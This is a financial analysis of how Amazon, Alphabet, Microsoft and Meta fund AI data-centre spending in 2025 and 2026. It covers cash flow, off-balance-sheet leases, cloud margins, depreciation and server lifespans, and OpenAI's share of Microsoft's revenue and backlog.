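Amazon reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion, up $37.6 billion from the twelve months to September 2025. Its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, so the extra operating cash covered only about 40% of the extra spending.

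Alphabet's free cash flow fell by $33.5 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, from $24.5 billion to −$9.1 billion. Higher capex accounts for $27.4 billion of the fall. The rest came from lower operating cash flow, partly for reasons that had little to do with data centres. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android phone software during the quarter. It also put $3.2 billion into inventory, partly to support sales of systems built around TPUs, the AI chips it designs. Without these two items, free cash flow would have been about −$0.6 billion.

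So the third quarter somewhat exaggerates how far Alphabet's capital spending had outrun its cash from operations, but the gap will probably be wider in the fourth. To meet its forecast for the year, Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion. Its operations brought in about $52 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If they bring in the same amount this time, spending will exceed that cash by $11 billion to $21 billion.

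### What filled the gap

Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from notes and new shares in the third quarter, more than four times its deficit. It also stopped buying back shares, which it had been doing a year earlier. The $32.0 billion left after covering the deficit would cover the likely fourth-quarter shortfall, if Alphabet has not used it for something else. The company seems to be raising money ahead of its spending rather than struggling to pay its bills.

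Amazon's deficit alone doesn't show how much of the money came from reserves and how much from borrowing. That split is in the financing section of its cash flow statement, not in its results highlights. Reserves could have covered much of the deficit, since Amazon (2026) reported $90.1 billion of cash, including restricted cash, at the start of the year. Its interest payments on debt fell from $2.6 billion in 2023 to $1.5 billion in 2025. These figures exclude interest added to the cost of assets under construction, so they understate the cost of borrowing for data centres.

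In the nine months to March 2026, Microsoft's operating cash flow covered its capex and $37.4 billion of dividends and buybacks, with several billion dollars to spare. The company issued no debt and repaid $3.0 billion. Its cash and short-term investments still fell from $94.6 billion to $78.3 billion, according to its March balance sheet (Microsoft, 2026). The fall came from other uses of cash, such as acquisitions and longer-term investments. A falling cash balance is therefore weak evidence that a company can't afford its data centres.

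### Leases, guarantees and joint ventures

A company can also obtain a data centre by promising to rent one that another firm pays to build. Until the lease begins, the promised rent appears in neither capex nor debt, though the company must disclose large commitments of this kind in the notes to its financial statements.

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, and $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not begun. Alphabet's finance chief gave investors a figure of $152 billion for "pre-commencement leases and other obligations". Adding that to the purchase commitments gives about $1.08 trillion.

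The purchase commitments are almost six times Alphabet's capex over the past twelve months, but the two are not directly comparable because the contracts run past 2031 and cover electricity and video rights, which are running costs, as well as chips and servers. Alphabet owes the money only as suppliers deliver, so the commitments are not debt, but they do make it harder to cut spending if demand is lower than expected. Customers have contracted to pay Alphabet $567.7 billion, much less than it has agreed to spend, although some of the purchases are for Search and YouTube, which cloud contracts were never meant to cover.

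Alphabet also guarantees other companies' rent. Lenders may hesitate to finance a data centre if they doubt that the tenant can pay for many years. If the tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and gets the use of the building, so the lender can rely on Alphabet's credit. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reported that these guarantees had grown from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $48.0 billion in September, with another $27.7 billion promised. Rijo's total, which also covers guarantees for power equipment, is $98.5 billion.

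The guarantees cost Alphabet little as long as the tenants pay. But several tenants could fail at once, most likely in a slump, when Alphabet would have the least use for their buildings. Alphabet is giving support in this arrangement by lending its credit to weaker companies, whereas in the subsidy claim it receives support.

Meta owns 20% of joint ventures that are building data centres in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion. It has committed to provide a fifth of that, about $8.2 billion, and its partners and their lenders will provide the other $32.8 billion. Meta will pay rent once the sites open in 2028 and 2029. As long as Meta does not control the projects, their debts normally stay off its balance sheet, but the rent is still a long-term obligation. Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's fifth would appear in its reported capex.

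Microsoft also relies on outside builders. Fitzgerald reports that the company cut its 2026 capital spending forecast by $5 billion because "third party capacity deliveries" were delayed, which suggests that the forecast includes equipment or buildings leased from others.

### Whether AWS pays for itself

Amazon publishes enough about AWS to estimate the division's cash position. The estimate is operating income plus depreciation, which is an expense that uses no cash, minus additions to property and equipment. The 2025 figures below come from the segment note in Amazon's annual report.

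| AWS, 2025 | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Operating income | 45.6 |
| Depreciation | 21.5 |
| Additions to property and equipment | −96.5 |
| **Estimated cash position** | **−29.4** |

AWS made a large profit in 2025 but still needed about $29 billion from elsewhere. To break even on this measure, it needed a profit equal to the amount by which its additions exceeded its depreciation. That amount rose from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $75.0 billion in 2025.

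The estimate is rough. It leaves out tax, which would make the shortfall larger, and share-based pay, which would make it smaller. The additions also include equipment that was leased or not yet paid for. Across the whole company, unpaid purchases rose by $10.2 billion and finance leases added $2.9 billion. If all of this belonged to AWS, its cash shortfall would have been $16.3 billion.

Amazon as a whole had free cash flow of $11.2 billion that year, so the rest of the company must have contributed roughly $27 billion to $41 billion, counting everything the AWS estimate leaves out. Much of that probably came from retail and advertising, together with credit from their suppliers. The two retail segments, which include advertising, had operating income of $34.3 billion in 2025.

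In the third quarter of 2026, AWS made $17.8 billion, and Fitzgerald put its capex at $51.1 billion. To cover that capex from its own cash, AWS would have needed to add back $33.3 billion of depreciation for the quarter, but it had only $21.5 billion in all of 2025. Amazon's retail segments, North America and International, together earned $10.3 billion before paying for their own warehouses and vans, so retail profits could no longer make up the difference.

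### How much advertising and software contribute

Alphabet and Microsoft do not publish property additions for their cloud businesses, so the same calculation is impossible for them. A cruder test is to compare cloud revenue with capex. Even with no running costs, a cloud business could not itself fund more data-centre spending than its revenue plus any money customers pay in advance.

| July to September 2026 | Cloud revenue ($ billions) | Capex ($ billions) | Least that came from elsewhere ($ billions) |
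|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 51.1 (AWS only) | 5.1 |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 51.4 (all of Alphabet) | 20.7 |
| Azure | 33.2 | 39.4 (all of Microsoft, cash) | 6.2 |

The true amounts are much larger, because cloud businesses do have to pay staff, electricity bills and taxes. But not all of this money subsidises the cloud. Alphabet's data centres also run Search and YouTube, and Microsoft's also run its office software, so those businesses are partly paying for their own equipment.

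For Alphabet, the main alternative source is Google Services, which includes its advertising. The segment's operating income in 2025 was $139.4 billion, about one and a half times the company's capex. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $39.2 billion, or 76% of capex, so it was no longer enough to cover it. Operating income is only a proxy for cash, since it is before tax and after depreciation, but those differences are too small to explain the drop relative to capex.

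Alphabet's advertising business is still growing. Rijo reports that clicks on ads on Search and Google's other properties rose 8% in the third quarter and the average price per click rose 4%, which together imply revenue growth of about 12%. But capex grew 114%, and no mature advertising business could match that pace for long, so Alphabet now sells notes and shares.

At Microsoft, the cash for capital spending comes mainly from software. Microsoft 365 and the other products outside Azure brought in $43.6 billion of the Agents and Infra segment's revenue in the September quarter. Their profit is unknown, but Microsoft's total operating income of $45.9 billion was slightly more than its headline capex. Microsoft is therefore in about the same position as Alphabet shortly before Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative, except that Microsoft has not needed to raise money.

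### Meta as a comparison

Meta, which has no large cloud business, spent $34.9 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, or 54% of its revenue. The share was 49% at Microsoft, 40% at Alphabet and 39% at Amazon, using the headline figures. If hyperscaler spending depended on payments from AI labs, Meta should have spent a much smaller share of its revenue than the other three.

All but about $1.5 billion of Meta's revenue came from advertising. Even if all of that $1.5 billion had come from AI labs spending their investors' money, it would have covered less than 5% of Meta's capital spending. Some advertisers are venture-backed AI companies, but nothing suggests that they make up a large part of a business that takes in $63 billion a quarter.

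Meta's spending shows that advertising profits and the hope of future AI products can be enough to motivate investment on this scale. It does not prove that Amazon or Microsoft would build as much without the labs, because Meta builds for its own products, while Amazon builds mostly for customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta is also under the same strain as the others. Its free cash flow was negative in the third quarter, and its forecast implies capex of $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth.

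### Do venture investors finance the hyperscalers directly?

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are all listed companies, and they funded their capital spending from sources other than venture capital. In the periods covered here, Microsoft paid out far more to lenders and shareholders than it raised from them. Alphabet covered its deficit with notes and listed shares. Amazon covered four-fifths of its purchases with cash from operations and the rest from its reserves, lenders or the stock market. Meta's projects do have outside investors as partners, but they are paying for buildings that Meta has agreed to rent, which is closer to property finance than to venture capital.

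Venture capital would come closest to funding capital spending directly if a lab used its investors' money to pay for computing in advance and the hyperscaler built with that money. Companies record these prepayments as deferred revenue. Alphabet's deferred revenue, which includes prepayments from every kind of customer, added $2.6 billion to its operating cash flow in the third quarter, about 5% of its capex. Any larger contribution from venture capital has to come through labs' ordinary payments for cloud services, which are already part of operating cash flow.

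## Whether cloud businesses earn a profit after depreciation

Venture capital reaches the hyperscalers mainly through AI labs' payments for cloud services, so it matters whether those payments cover the cost of the services. If depreciation is realistic, a cloud business's operating income shows whether its customers cover the cost of the equipment they use. If the business loses money, someone other than its customers is paying part of its costs.

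### Margins since 2023

In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had an operating margin of 38.6% and Google Cloud 36.2%. The annual figures below come from the segment notes in Amazon's and Alphabet's annual reports, and the quarterly figures come from Amazon, Xinhua and Haranas.

| Period | AWS revenue ($ billions) | AWS operating income ($ billions) | AWS margin | Google Cloud revenue ($ billions) | Google Cloud operating income ($ billions) | Google Cloud margin |
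|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90.8 | 24.6 | 27.1% | 33.1 | 1.7 | 5.2% |
| 2024 | 107.6 | 39.8 | 37.0% | 43.2 | 6.1 | 14.1% |
| 2025 | 128.7 | 45.6 | 35.4% | 58.7 | 13.9 | 23.7% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 33.0 | 11.4 | 34.6% | 15.2 | 3.6 | 23.7% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 46.0 | 17.8 | 38.6% | 30.7 | 11.1 | 36.2% |

AWS's margin fell in 2025 but has since passed its 2024 level, and Google Cloud's is seven times its 2023 level. If AI services were losing a lot of money, these margins should have shrunk as AI grew.

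AI accounts for much of the new revenue, so the growth in profit is more informative than the totals. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS's revenue was $13.0 billion higher than a year earlier, and its operating income was $6.3 billion higher. Google Cloud's revenue rose by $15.5 billion and its operating income by $7.5 billion. Each business kept just under half of its additional revenue as operating profit, well above its average margin.

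AWS's margin rose after 2023 even though its depreciation grew faster than its revenue. Depreciation rose from 13.8% of revenue in 2023 to 16.7% in 2025, while all other costs fell from 59% to 48%. Other costs can't keep falling at that rate indefinitely, and once their share of revenue stops falling, any further rise in depreciation's share will reduce the margin.

Google Cloud's margin is harder to interpret because the segment now sells computing hardware as well as renting it out. When Google rents out its TPU chips, it depreciates them over several years. When it sells a TPU system, it generally records the whole sale and the whole cost on delivery. Alphabet's managers said on the second-quarter earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, that they expected hardware sales to reduce the cloud margin and that capacity rented from other companies was costly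 in the short term. The segment's margin was still 36.2% in the following quarter.

### Microsoft Cloud's gross margin

Microsoft does not publish Azure's profit, so the closest available measure is Microsoft Cloud's gross margin. It fell from 71% in the September 2024 quarter to 65% in the June 2026 quarter. The full-year margin fell from 69% in fiscal 2025 to 66% in fiscal 2026. Microsoft attributed the decline mainly to building more AI infrastructure and to customers' growing use of AI features, partly offset by efficiency gains.

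The annual figures imply that Microsoft Cloud's gross profit grew from about $117 billion to $142 billion, while its revenue grew from $168.9 billion to $214.4 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue brought in about 55 cents of gross profit, compared with an average of 69 cents the year before. The true figure could be anywhere from 51 to 59 cents, because Microsoft rounds its margins to whole percentages. So Microsoft's newer cloud business is less profitable than its older business, but its revenue is still well above its direct costs.

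Part of the decline would have happened even if no product had become less profitable. Azure grew 41% in fiscal 2026, while Microsoft Cloud as a whole grew 27%. Under its older definition, Azure rose from about 45% to 50% of Microsoft Cloud's revenue. If, for illustration, Azure's gross margin were 25 percentage points below that of the other products, this shift alone would lower the combined margin by more than a point.

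Operating profit has held up better. In the Agents and Infra segment, research, sales and administrative expenses fell from about 21% to 19% of revenue in fiscal 2026, which offset the rise in direct costs. Haranas reported that the segment's operating income rose another 24% in the September 2026 quarter.

### How a profitable segment can hide a loss on AI

A segment's margin is an average over many products. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, quoted by Haranas, says it has 18 product lines that each bring in more than $1 billion a year. If one of them took in $1 billion a year and cost $2 billion to provide, it would lower the segment's margin by less than one percentage point.

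A company might accept such a loss on an AI product if the product led customers to buy more of its other services. In remarks that Fitzgerald reproduces, Jassy told investors that when AWS customers spend more on AI, they also buy more of AWS's ordinary computing, storage and networking.

A loss on AI services as a whole would be harder to hide. The table shows the operating margin that the rest of each business would have needed in the third quarter of 2026 to produce the reported profit if AI had only broken even.

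| AI's share of the segment's revenue | Margin needed on AWS's other products | Margin needed on Google Cloud's other products |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 45% |
| 40% | 64% | 60% |
| 60% | 97% | 91% |

Neither company reports AI's share of revenue in its segment accounts. If that share is 20%, AI could easily be losing money. If it is 40%, AI would make a loss only if AWS's other products had an operating margin above 64%. AWS's overall margin was 27% in 2023, when AI was a much smaller part of the business. Amazon may have cut the cost of its older services since then, but a margin above 64% seems unlikely.

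The growth figures support the same conclusion. If half of the revenue that each business added over the past year had come from AI services sold at cost, the other half would have had to be about 97% profit, unless existing services also became more profitable. For Google Cloud, "cost" excludes the cost of developing Google's general models, which Alphabet records outside the segment.

### Why depreciation trails spending

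All these margins depend on depreciation, which is still small compared with recent spending. A company begins to depreciate a data centre only when the building is ready for use. Until then, the company records the cost on its balance sheet as construction in progress, which does not reduce profit. *Mind The GAAP Again* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes the financial journalist Bryce Elder, who points out that the delay can be very long because data centres take years to build.

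Even after equipment starts work, a company records its cost as an expense gradually. The invented company from the first section paid $90 million for servers in January and charged $15 million a year in depreciation for six years. Suppose it doubles its purchases to $180 million in the second year and $360 million in the third, then keeps them at $360 million. Its depreciation is as follows.

| Year | Purchases ($ millions) | Depreciation ($ millions) |
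|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 15 |
| 2 | 180 | 45 |
| 3 | 360 | 105 |
| 4 | 360 | 165 |
| 5 | 360 | 225 |
| 6 | 360 | 285 |
| 7 | 360 | 330 |
| 8 | 360 | 360 |

Spending stops growing after the third year, but depreciation more than triples over the next five years. If the company's revenue also stopped growing in the third year, a healthy profit could turn into a large loss without any new decision by its managers.

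The hyperscalers' depreciation is rising quickly but is still well below their purchases of property and equipment. Alphabet's depreciation was $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, up 35% from a year earlier, according to FXStreet's *Alphabet stock rises on strong Q2 earnings* (2025). By the third quarter of 2026 it had reached $8.4 billion, a sixth of that quarter's purchases. AWS's additions to property and equipment were twice its depreciation in 2023 and four and a half times its depreciation in 2025.

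The companies acknowledge that larger depreciation charges are coming. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts after the first quarter of 2026 that investment would keep putting pressure on profits through depreciation and data-centre running costs such as energy (Durán, *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth*). Early in 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet could record more than $680 billion of depreciation over four years, and that Alphabet's yearly charge could quadruple by the end of 2028. DSHR's Blog argues that the forecast is generous to the companies because it assumes that AI chips last up to six years. Alphabet has raised its capex forecast for 2026 by $20 billion since January.

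Google Cloud's costs also do not yet include Alphabet's leases that have not begun, which Rijo put at $130.5 billion. If we assume these leases run for 15 years on average, they will eventually cost about $2.2 billion a quarter.

### What one quarter of Alphabet's spending will cost

Alphabet discloses enough to estimate the depreciation on its recent purchases. Fitzgerald quotes Ashkenazi saying that about 65% of the third quarter's technical infrastructure spending went to servers and networking equipment, and the other 35% to data centres. Technical infrastructure was the "vast majority" of the $51.4 billion of capex, so the estimate below applies this split to the full amount.

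The quarterly charge is the asset's cost divided by the number of quarters in its life, which is 24 for a six-year life. The table uses an assumed life of 20 years for data centres, which is within Alphabet's range.

| | Cost ($ billions) | Charge per quarter, six-year servers ($ billions) | Charge per quarter, three-year servers ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | 33.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
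| Data centres | 18.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **51.4** | **1.6** | **3.0** |

The lifespan of the data centre buildings affects the total much less than the lifespan of the servers does. With six-year servers, the total would be $2.0 billion if all the buildings lasted seven years and $1.5 billion if they all lasted 40.

One quarter's purchases will add $1.6 billion to Alphabet's costs in every later quarter of the servers' assumed life. A year of spending at that rate would add $6.5 billion a quarter, or $12.0 billion if the servers were assumed to last three years.

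Google Cloud will bear only part of the new charge, because it shares the data centres with the rest of Alphabet. The next table shows what its 36.2% margin would become if it bore half or all of the charge while its revenue and other costs stayed the same.

| Spending added | Part charged to Google Cloud | Margin, six-year servers | Margin, three-year servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Half | 33.6% | 31.3% |
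| One quarter | All | 30.9% | 26.4% |
| Four quarters | Half | 25.7% | 16.6% |
| Four quarters | All | 15.1% | −3.0% |

Google Cloud makes a loss only in the harshest case, which assumes that it pays for all of Alphabet's new equipment, that the servers last three years, and that a year of building brings in no new revenue. Its revenue actually doubled over the past year.

The calculation also assumes that equipment enters service at once and that no old equipment drops out of the accounts, so it can overstate the rise in depreciation. Alphabet spent about $184 billion between July 2025 and September 2026. If its servers last six years, the same method predicts that this spending would add $5.8 billion to quarterly depreciation, but the actual increase since the second quarter of 2025 was $3.4 billion. Some of the difference is due to older servers reaching the end of their assumed lives,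 and the rest is depreciation that Alphabet has yet to record.

Amazon doesn't publish the same split for AWS. If it matches Alphabet's, AWS's third-quarter capex of $51.1 billion would add $1.9 billion to quarterly depreciation, with servers depreciated over five years. A full year of capex at that rate would add $7.5 billion a quarter and reduce AWS's margin from 38.6% to 22%, again assuming no revenue growth. Depreciating servers over three years would reduce the margin to 13%. After a second year of this spending without growth, AWS would be barely profitable with five-year servers and losing money with three-year ones. Amazon, however, projects that AWS will grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

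### How long the companies say servers last

Auditors check a company's estimate of how long its equipment will be useful, but more than one estimate can be defensible. The three companies' annual reports record these changes to their estimates for servers.

| Company | Assumed life of servers |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Three years before 2020, four from 2020, five from 2022, six from 2024, and back to five for some servers from 2025 |
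| Alphabet | Three years before 2021, four from 2021, six from 2023 |
| Microsoft | Three years before July 2020, four from July 2020, six from July 2022 |

All three had doubled the assumed life by 2024, and only Amazon has since reversed any of that change. It attributed the reversal to faster technological development, particularly in AI, and expected the shorter life to lower its 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion. Amazon also retired some servers and networking equipment early, which cost it about $0.9 billion in the last quarter of 2024.

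Lengthening the lives visibly raised cloud profits. According to DSHR's Blog, the change added $3 billion to Alphabet's 2023 earnings. Alphabet's annual report put the reduction in depreciation at $3.9 billion before tax. Google Cloud made its first annual profit that year, of $1.7 billion. If more than 44% of the reduction in depreciation was in Google Cloud, the segment would have made a loss under the old assumption.

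The effect at AWS was smaller relative to its profit. Amazon's change in 2024 reduced company-wide depreciation by about $3.2 billion. Even if the entire reduction were at AWS, it would account for only three of the ten percentage points by which AWS's margin rose that year.

### The case that the lives are too long

Michael Burry, an investor who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, calls the lengthening of useful lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimates that the industry will understate its depreciation by $176 billion over three years. The companies disclosed the changes and their auditors accepted them, so "fraud" is a strong word for a disagreement over an estimate, but Burry's underlying argument is serious.

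The usual defence of long depreciation periods is that customers still rent chips that are three or four years old. Burry, quoted by DSHR's Blog, answers that "Just because something is used does not mean it is profitable." Airlines keep old planes for busy holidays but make little money on them. A hypothetical server shows how this can happen. It costs $60,000, lasts six years and needs $5,000 of power and upkeep a year, while its rent falls as newer chips appear.

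| Year | Rent ($) | Left after running costs ($) | Profit after $10,000 of depreciation ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 27,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 26,000 | 21,000 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 7,000 | −3,000 |
| 6 | 8,000 | 3,000 | −7,000 |
| **Total** | **114,000** | **84,000** | **24,000** |

The rent always exceeds the running costs, so the owner is right to keep the server running for all six years, and six years is an accurate estimate of its useful life. But equal yearly depreciation charges make the server look very profitable at first and unprofitable later. Its margin is 53% in the first year and 21% over its whole life.

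A fast-growing cloud business owns mostly new servers. If a company doubled its purchases of this server every year for six years, it would report a margin of 44% in the sixth year, although each server's margin over its whole life is only 21%. If rents do fall like this, some of AWS's and Google Cloud's current profit comes from having mostly new servers and will disappear when growth slows. A fixed-price contract for the server's whole life avoids this problem, provided the customer can keep paying.

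How quickly rents fall depends partly on Nvidia, which switched in 2024 to releasing a new AI chip every year. DSHR's Blog quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying of the previous generation that "you couldn't give Hoppers away" once the company's Blackwell chips shipped in volume. The blog argues that AI chips, like cars, lose value early, so equal yearly depreciation charges are too low at the start.

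### The reply, and the evidence so far

In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Steve Cooper, who writes about company accounts for investors, was "not persuaded that the useful-life estimates are unreasonable" (Cooper, 2026). Cooper identifies two other accounting problems that would remain even if the estimates were right.

US accounting rules do not require a company to depreciate the parts of an asset separately. Suppose a $100,000 server contains $60,000 of chips that last four years, while its other parts last eight. The annual charge for the first four years is $20,000 if the company depreciates the parts separately, but about $16,700 if it depreciates the whole server over six years. The lower charge makes early profits look better and makes it harder to see how soon the company will have to buy new chips.

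Cooper's other concern is that companies apply a changed estimate only to future years. Suppose a company buys $60 million of servers and assumes they will last four years, so it records $15 million of depreciation a year. After two years, it decides they will last six. It spreads the remaining $30 million over four more years, and the yearly charge drops to $7.5 million. Had it assumed six years from the start, the charge would have been $10 million. Reported profits in years three and four are therefore higher than if the company had used either assumption throughout. Conversely, a company that shortens the assumed life of its servers late must record unusually large charges for the remaining years.

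Conditions in 2026 have helped hyperscalers keep earning money from old chips. Despite Huang's remark, DSHR's Blog accepted in February that older hardware could still make money, because customers could not get enough of the newer kind. In October, Jassy and Hood were both still describing a shortage of computing capacity. Higher memory prices, which led Amazon to raise its spending plan, also make old servers more expensive to replace, giving companies more reason to keep them.

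But evidence from a shortage is a poor guide to what a chip bought in 2026 will earn in 2031. According to the blog, older hardware will lose its value once supply catches up. Amazon's early retirements are evidence against long useful lives, although they covered only some of its equipment. The record is also short. Alphabet bought more equipment in the year to September 2026 than in 2024 and the first half of 2025 combined, so most of its AI hardware is too new to show how it will age.

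The dispute matters less for profits already reported. If Amazon had always assumed useful lives half as long, AWS's depreciation in 2025 would have been at most double the $21.5 billion it recorded. AWS would still have earned at least $24.1 billion, a margin of 19%. Doubling all of Alphabet's depreciation for the third quarter of 2026 and charging the whole increase to Google Cloud would still leave it with a $2.7 billion profit.

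Burry's own estimate of the understatement, which averages about $59 billion a year across the industry, leads to a similar result. AWS and Google Cloud together earned $28.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $116 billion at an annual rate. Deducting the entire understatement, including other companies' shares, would leave them about half of their profit.

### Reported cost and full cost

AWS and Google Cloud are therefore each selling their services overall at no less than reported cost today. Depreciating servers over shorter lives would reduce their profits but not eliminate them. The minimum profit calculated from Microsoft's old segments supports the same conclusion for Azure, though less precisely.

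Reported costs still leave out the cost of capital, which is the return lenders and shareholders expect. Both companies deduct interest after calculating operating income, and neither charges it to its cloud segment. If Alphabet borrowed $51.4 billion at an assumed 5%, it would pay about $0.6 billion of interest a quarter, on top of the $1.6 billion of depreciation. A cloud business could cover all its reported costs and still earn less than its shareholders would have made by investing elsewhere.

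The test also can't detect a sale to one customer below cost. Suppose AWS had charged a lab $5 billion in the third quarter for computing that cost $6 billion to provide. Without that $1 billion loss, AWS's margin would have been 40.8% instead of 38.6%, but nobody outside Amazon could have identified the loss from the segment accounts.

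## How much cloud revenue comes from AI labs

OpenAI supplied about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and as much as 30% of Azure's. Amazon and Alphabet don't have to publish such a figure unless a lab becomes a much larger customer, so outsiders can only put bounds on the labs' share of AWS and Google Cloud revenue. The labs' share of a cloud business's revenue is the most that their investors could be funding through them.

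### What companies must disclose about large customers

ASC 280 requires a company to disclose the revenue from any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its total, and the segment that earned it, but not the customer's name. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the test applies to a single year's revenue, whereas the labs' largest contracts run for about five to twenty years. A lab can therefore sign a contract worth several years of a supplier's revenue and stay below the threshold until the large payments begin.

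The table shows how much one customer could have paid in the third quarter of 2026 before reaching 10%. The last column assumes the customer paid nothing a year earlier.

| Company and cloud business | 10% of company revenue ($ billions) | As a share of cloud revenue | As a share of the cloud's growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AWS | 20.2 | 44% | More than all of it |
| Alphabet, Google Cloud | 12.7 | 41% | 82% |
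| Microsoft, Azure | 9.2 | 28% | 86% |

So a single lab could have supplied all of AWS's growth and most of Google Cloud's without either company having to report it.

Companies must also disclose material dealings with related parties, even if these bring in far less than 10% of revenue. Related parties include any company in which the supplier's stake gives it significant influence. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, and Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 was the first to include its revenue from OpenAI. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic, but the rule would apply to them only if those stakes gave them significant influence.

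Companies also report their backlog as one total for all customers. This leaves out most pay-as-you-go use, because those customers haven't committed to future spending. Labs tend to sign long contracts, so they usually make up a larger share of a cloud company's backlog than of its current revenue.

### OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including revenue-sharing payments, according to its annual report, as quoted by Zitron in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI*. This was 7.3% of Microsoft's total revenue, which is consistent with the report's statement that no customer accounted for more than 10%.

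OpenAI passed that line in the following quarter. Citing Microsoft's quarterly filing, Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI between July and September. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface computers.

OpenAI's importance looks very different depending on which total we compare it with.

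| OpenAI's payments as a share of | Year to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All Microsoft revenue | 7% | 11% |
| Microsoft Cloud revenue | 11% | 16% |
| Azure revenue | 24% | 30% |

The cloud percentages are upper limits because they are calculated as if Microsoft recorded everything OpenAI pays it as cloud revenue. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent*, the payments cover computing, model development costs and a share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft may record some of this outside Azure.

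We can estimate a lower limit by removing the share of OpenAI's revenue that goes to Microsoft, which press reports have put at 20%. Cape Fear Advisors cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. That implies less than $12.5 billion for the quarter, of which Microsoft would receive at most $2.5 billion. Subtracting this from Microsoft's total revenue from OpenAI leaves $7.5 billion, or 23% of Azure's revenue. OpenAI probably supplied between 23% and 30% of Azure's revenue in the quarter.

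OpenAI's share of Azure's growth was larger. Azure's revenue rose 48% over the year, or about $10.8 billion. Microsoft has not disclosed OpenAI's payments for the September 2025 quarter, but that quarter falls in the year in which OpenAI paid $24.1 billion. If its payments grew by the same percentage every quarter until they reached $10 billion, they were about $4.2 billion in the September 2025 quarter. On that assumption, OpenAI supplied $5.8 billion of Azure's growth, slightly more than half, and Azure's revenue from all other customers grew by about 28%.

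Microsoft (2026) said on its July 2026 earnings call that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than "frontier model companies". This is consistent with OpenAI's 11% share of Microsoft Cloud revenue, and implies that other labs account for very little. But Microsoft Cloud includes office software, which labs buy in small amounts, so OpenAI's share of Azure revenue alone is about twice as large.

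OpenAI seems to have been paying its bills on time. It owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, which was 7.4% of what all customers owed and almost the same as its share of Microsoft's revenue. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reported that the debt had grown to $7.2 billion by the end of September, which was still less than Microsoft charged OpenAI in one quarter.

### Where the 70% estimate comes from

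In August 2026, Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June. The figure for revenue from OpenAI, $24.1 billion, comes from Microsoft's annual report. Bloomberg had to estimate total AI revenue because Microsoft had published only a run rate of $37 billion for March, up 123% in a year. In an explanation quoted by Zitron, Bloomberg assumed that growth continued at the same rate and put the year's AI revenue at roughly $34 billion.

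We can reproduce the $34 billion by treating the run rate as four times the March quarter's revenue, which makes that quarter's revenue $9.25 billion. Growth of 123% a year is about 22% a quarter, and we can use that rate to estimate revenue in the other three quarters.

| Quarter ending | Estimated AI revenue ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 6.2 |
| December 2025 | 7.6 |
| March 2026 | 9.25 |
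| June 2026 | 11.3 |
| **Year** | **34.3** |

Dividing $24.1 billion by $34.3 billion gives OpenAI a 70% share. If Microsoft instead calculated the run rate by multiplying March's revenue by twelve, the year's total would be about $32 billion and OpenAI's share would be 75%.

The finding that OpenAI supplied more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue is much more certain than the exact percentage. For OpenAI's share to be below half, that revenue would have had to exceed $48.2 billion. If revenue was rising, the first three quarters contributed at most about $27.8 billion, so the June quarter would have needed more than $20 billion, over twice the March figure.

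The two numbers may not cover exactly the same services. Microsoft lists OpenAI among the customers for its Cobalt processors, which do general-purpose computing. If Microsoft doesn't count revenue from that computing as AI revenue, the 70% figure is too high. It is also a share of AI revenue only, which was about a tenth of Microsoft's total revenue that year.

### OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog

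Microsoft's backlog from business customers was $368 billion in June 2025, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. In October, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and by December the backlog had reached $625 billion. Microsoft (2026) said on its January 2026 earnings call that about 45% of this, or roughly $281 billion, was from OpenAI.

By June 2026 the backlog was $678 billion. Microsoft said it had grown 84% over the year, or 25% excluding OpenAI. The backlog excluding OpenAI can't have been more than the full $368 billion in June 2025, so after growing 25% it was at most $460 billion. OpenAI therefore accounted for at least $218 billion, or 32% of the June 2026 backlog.

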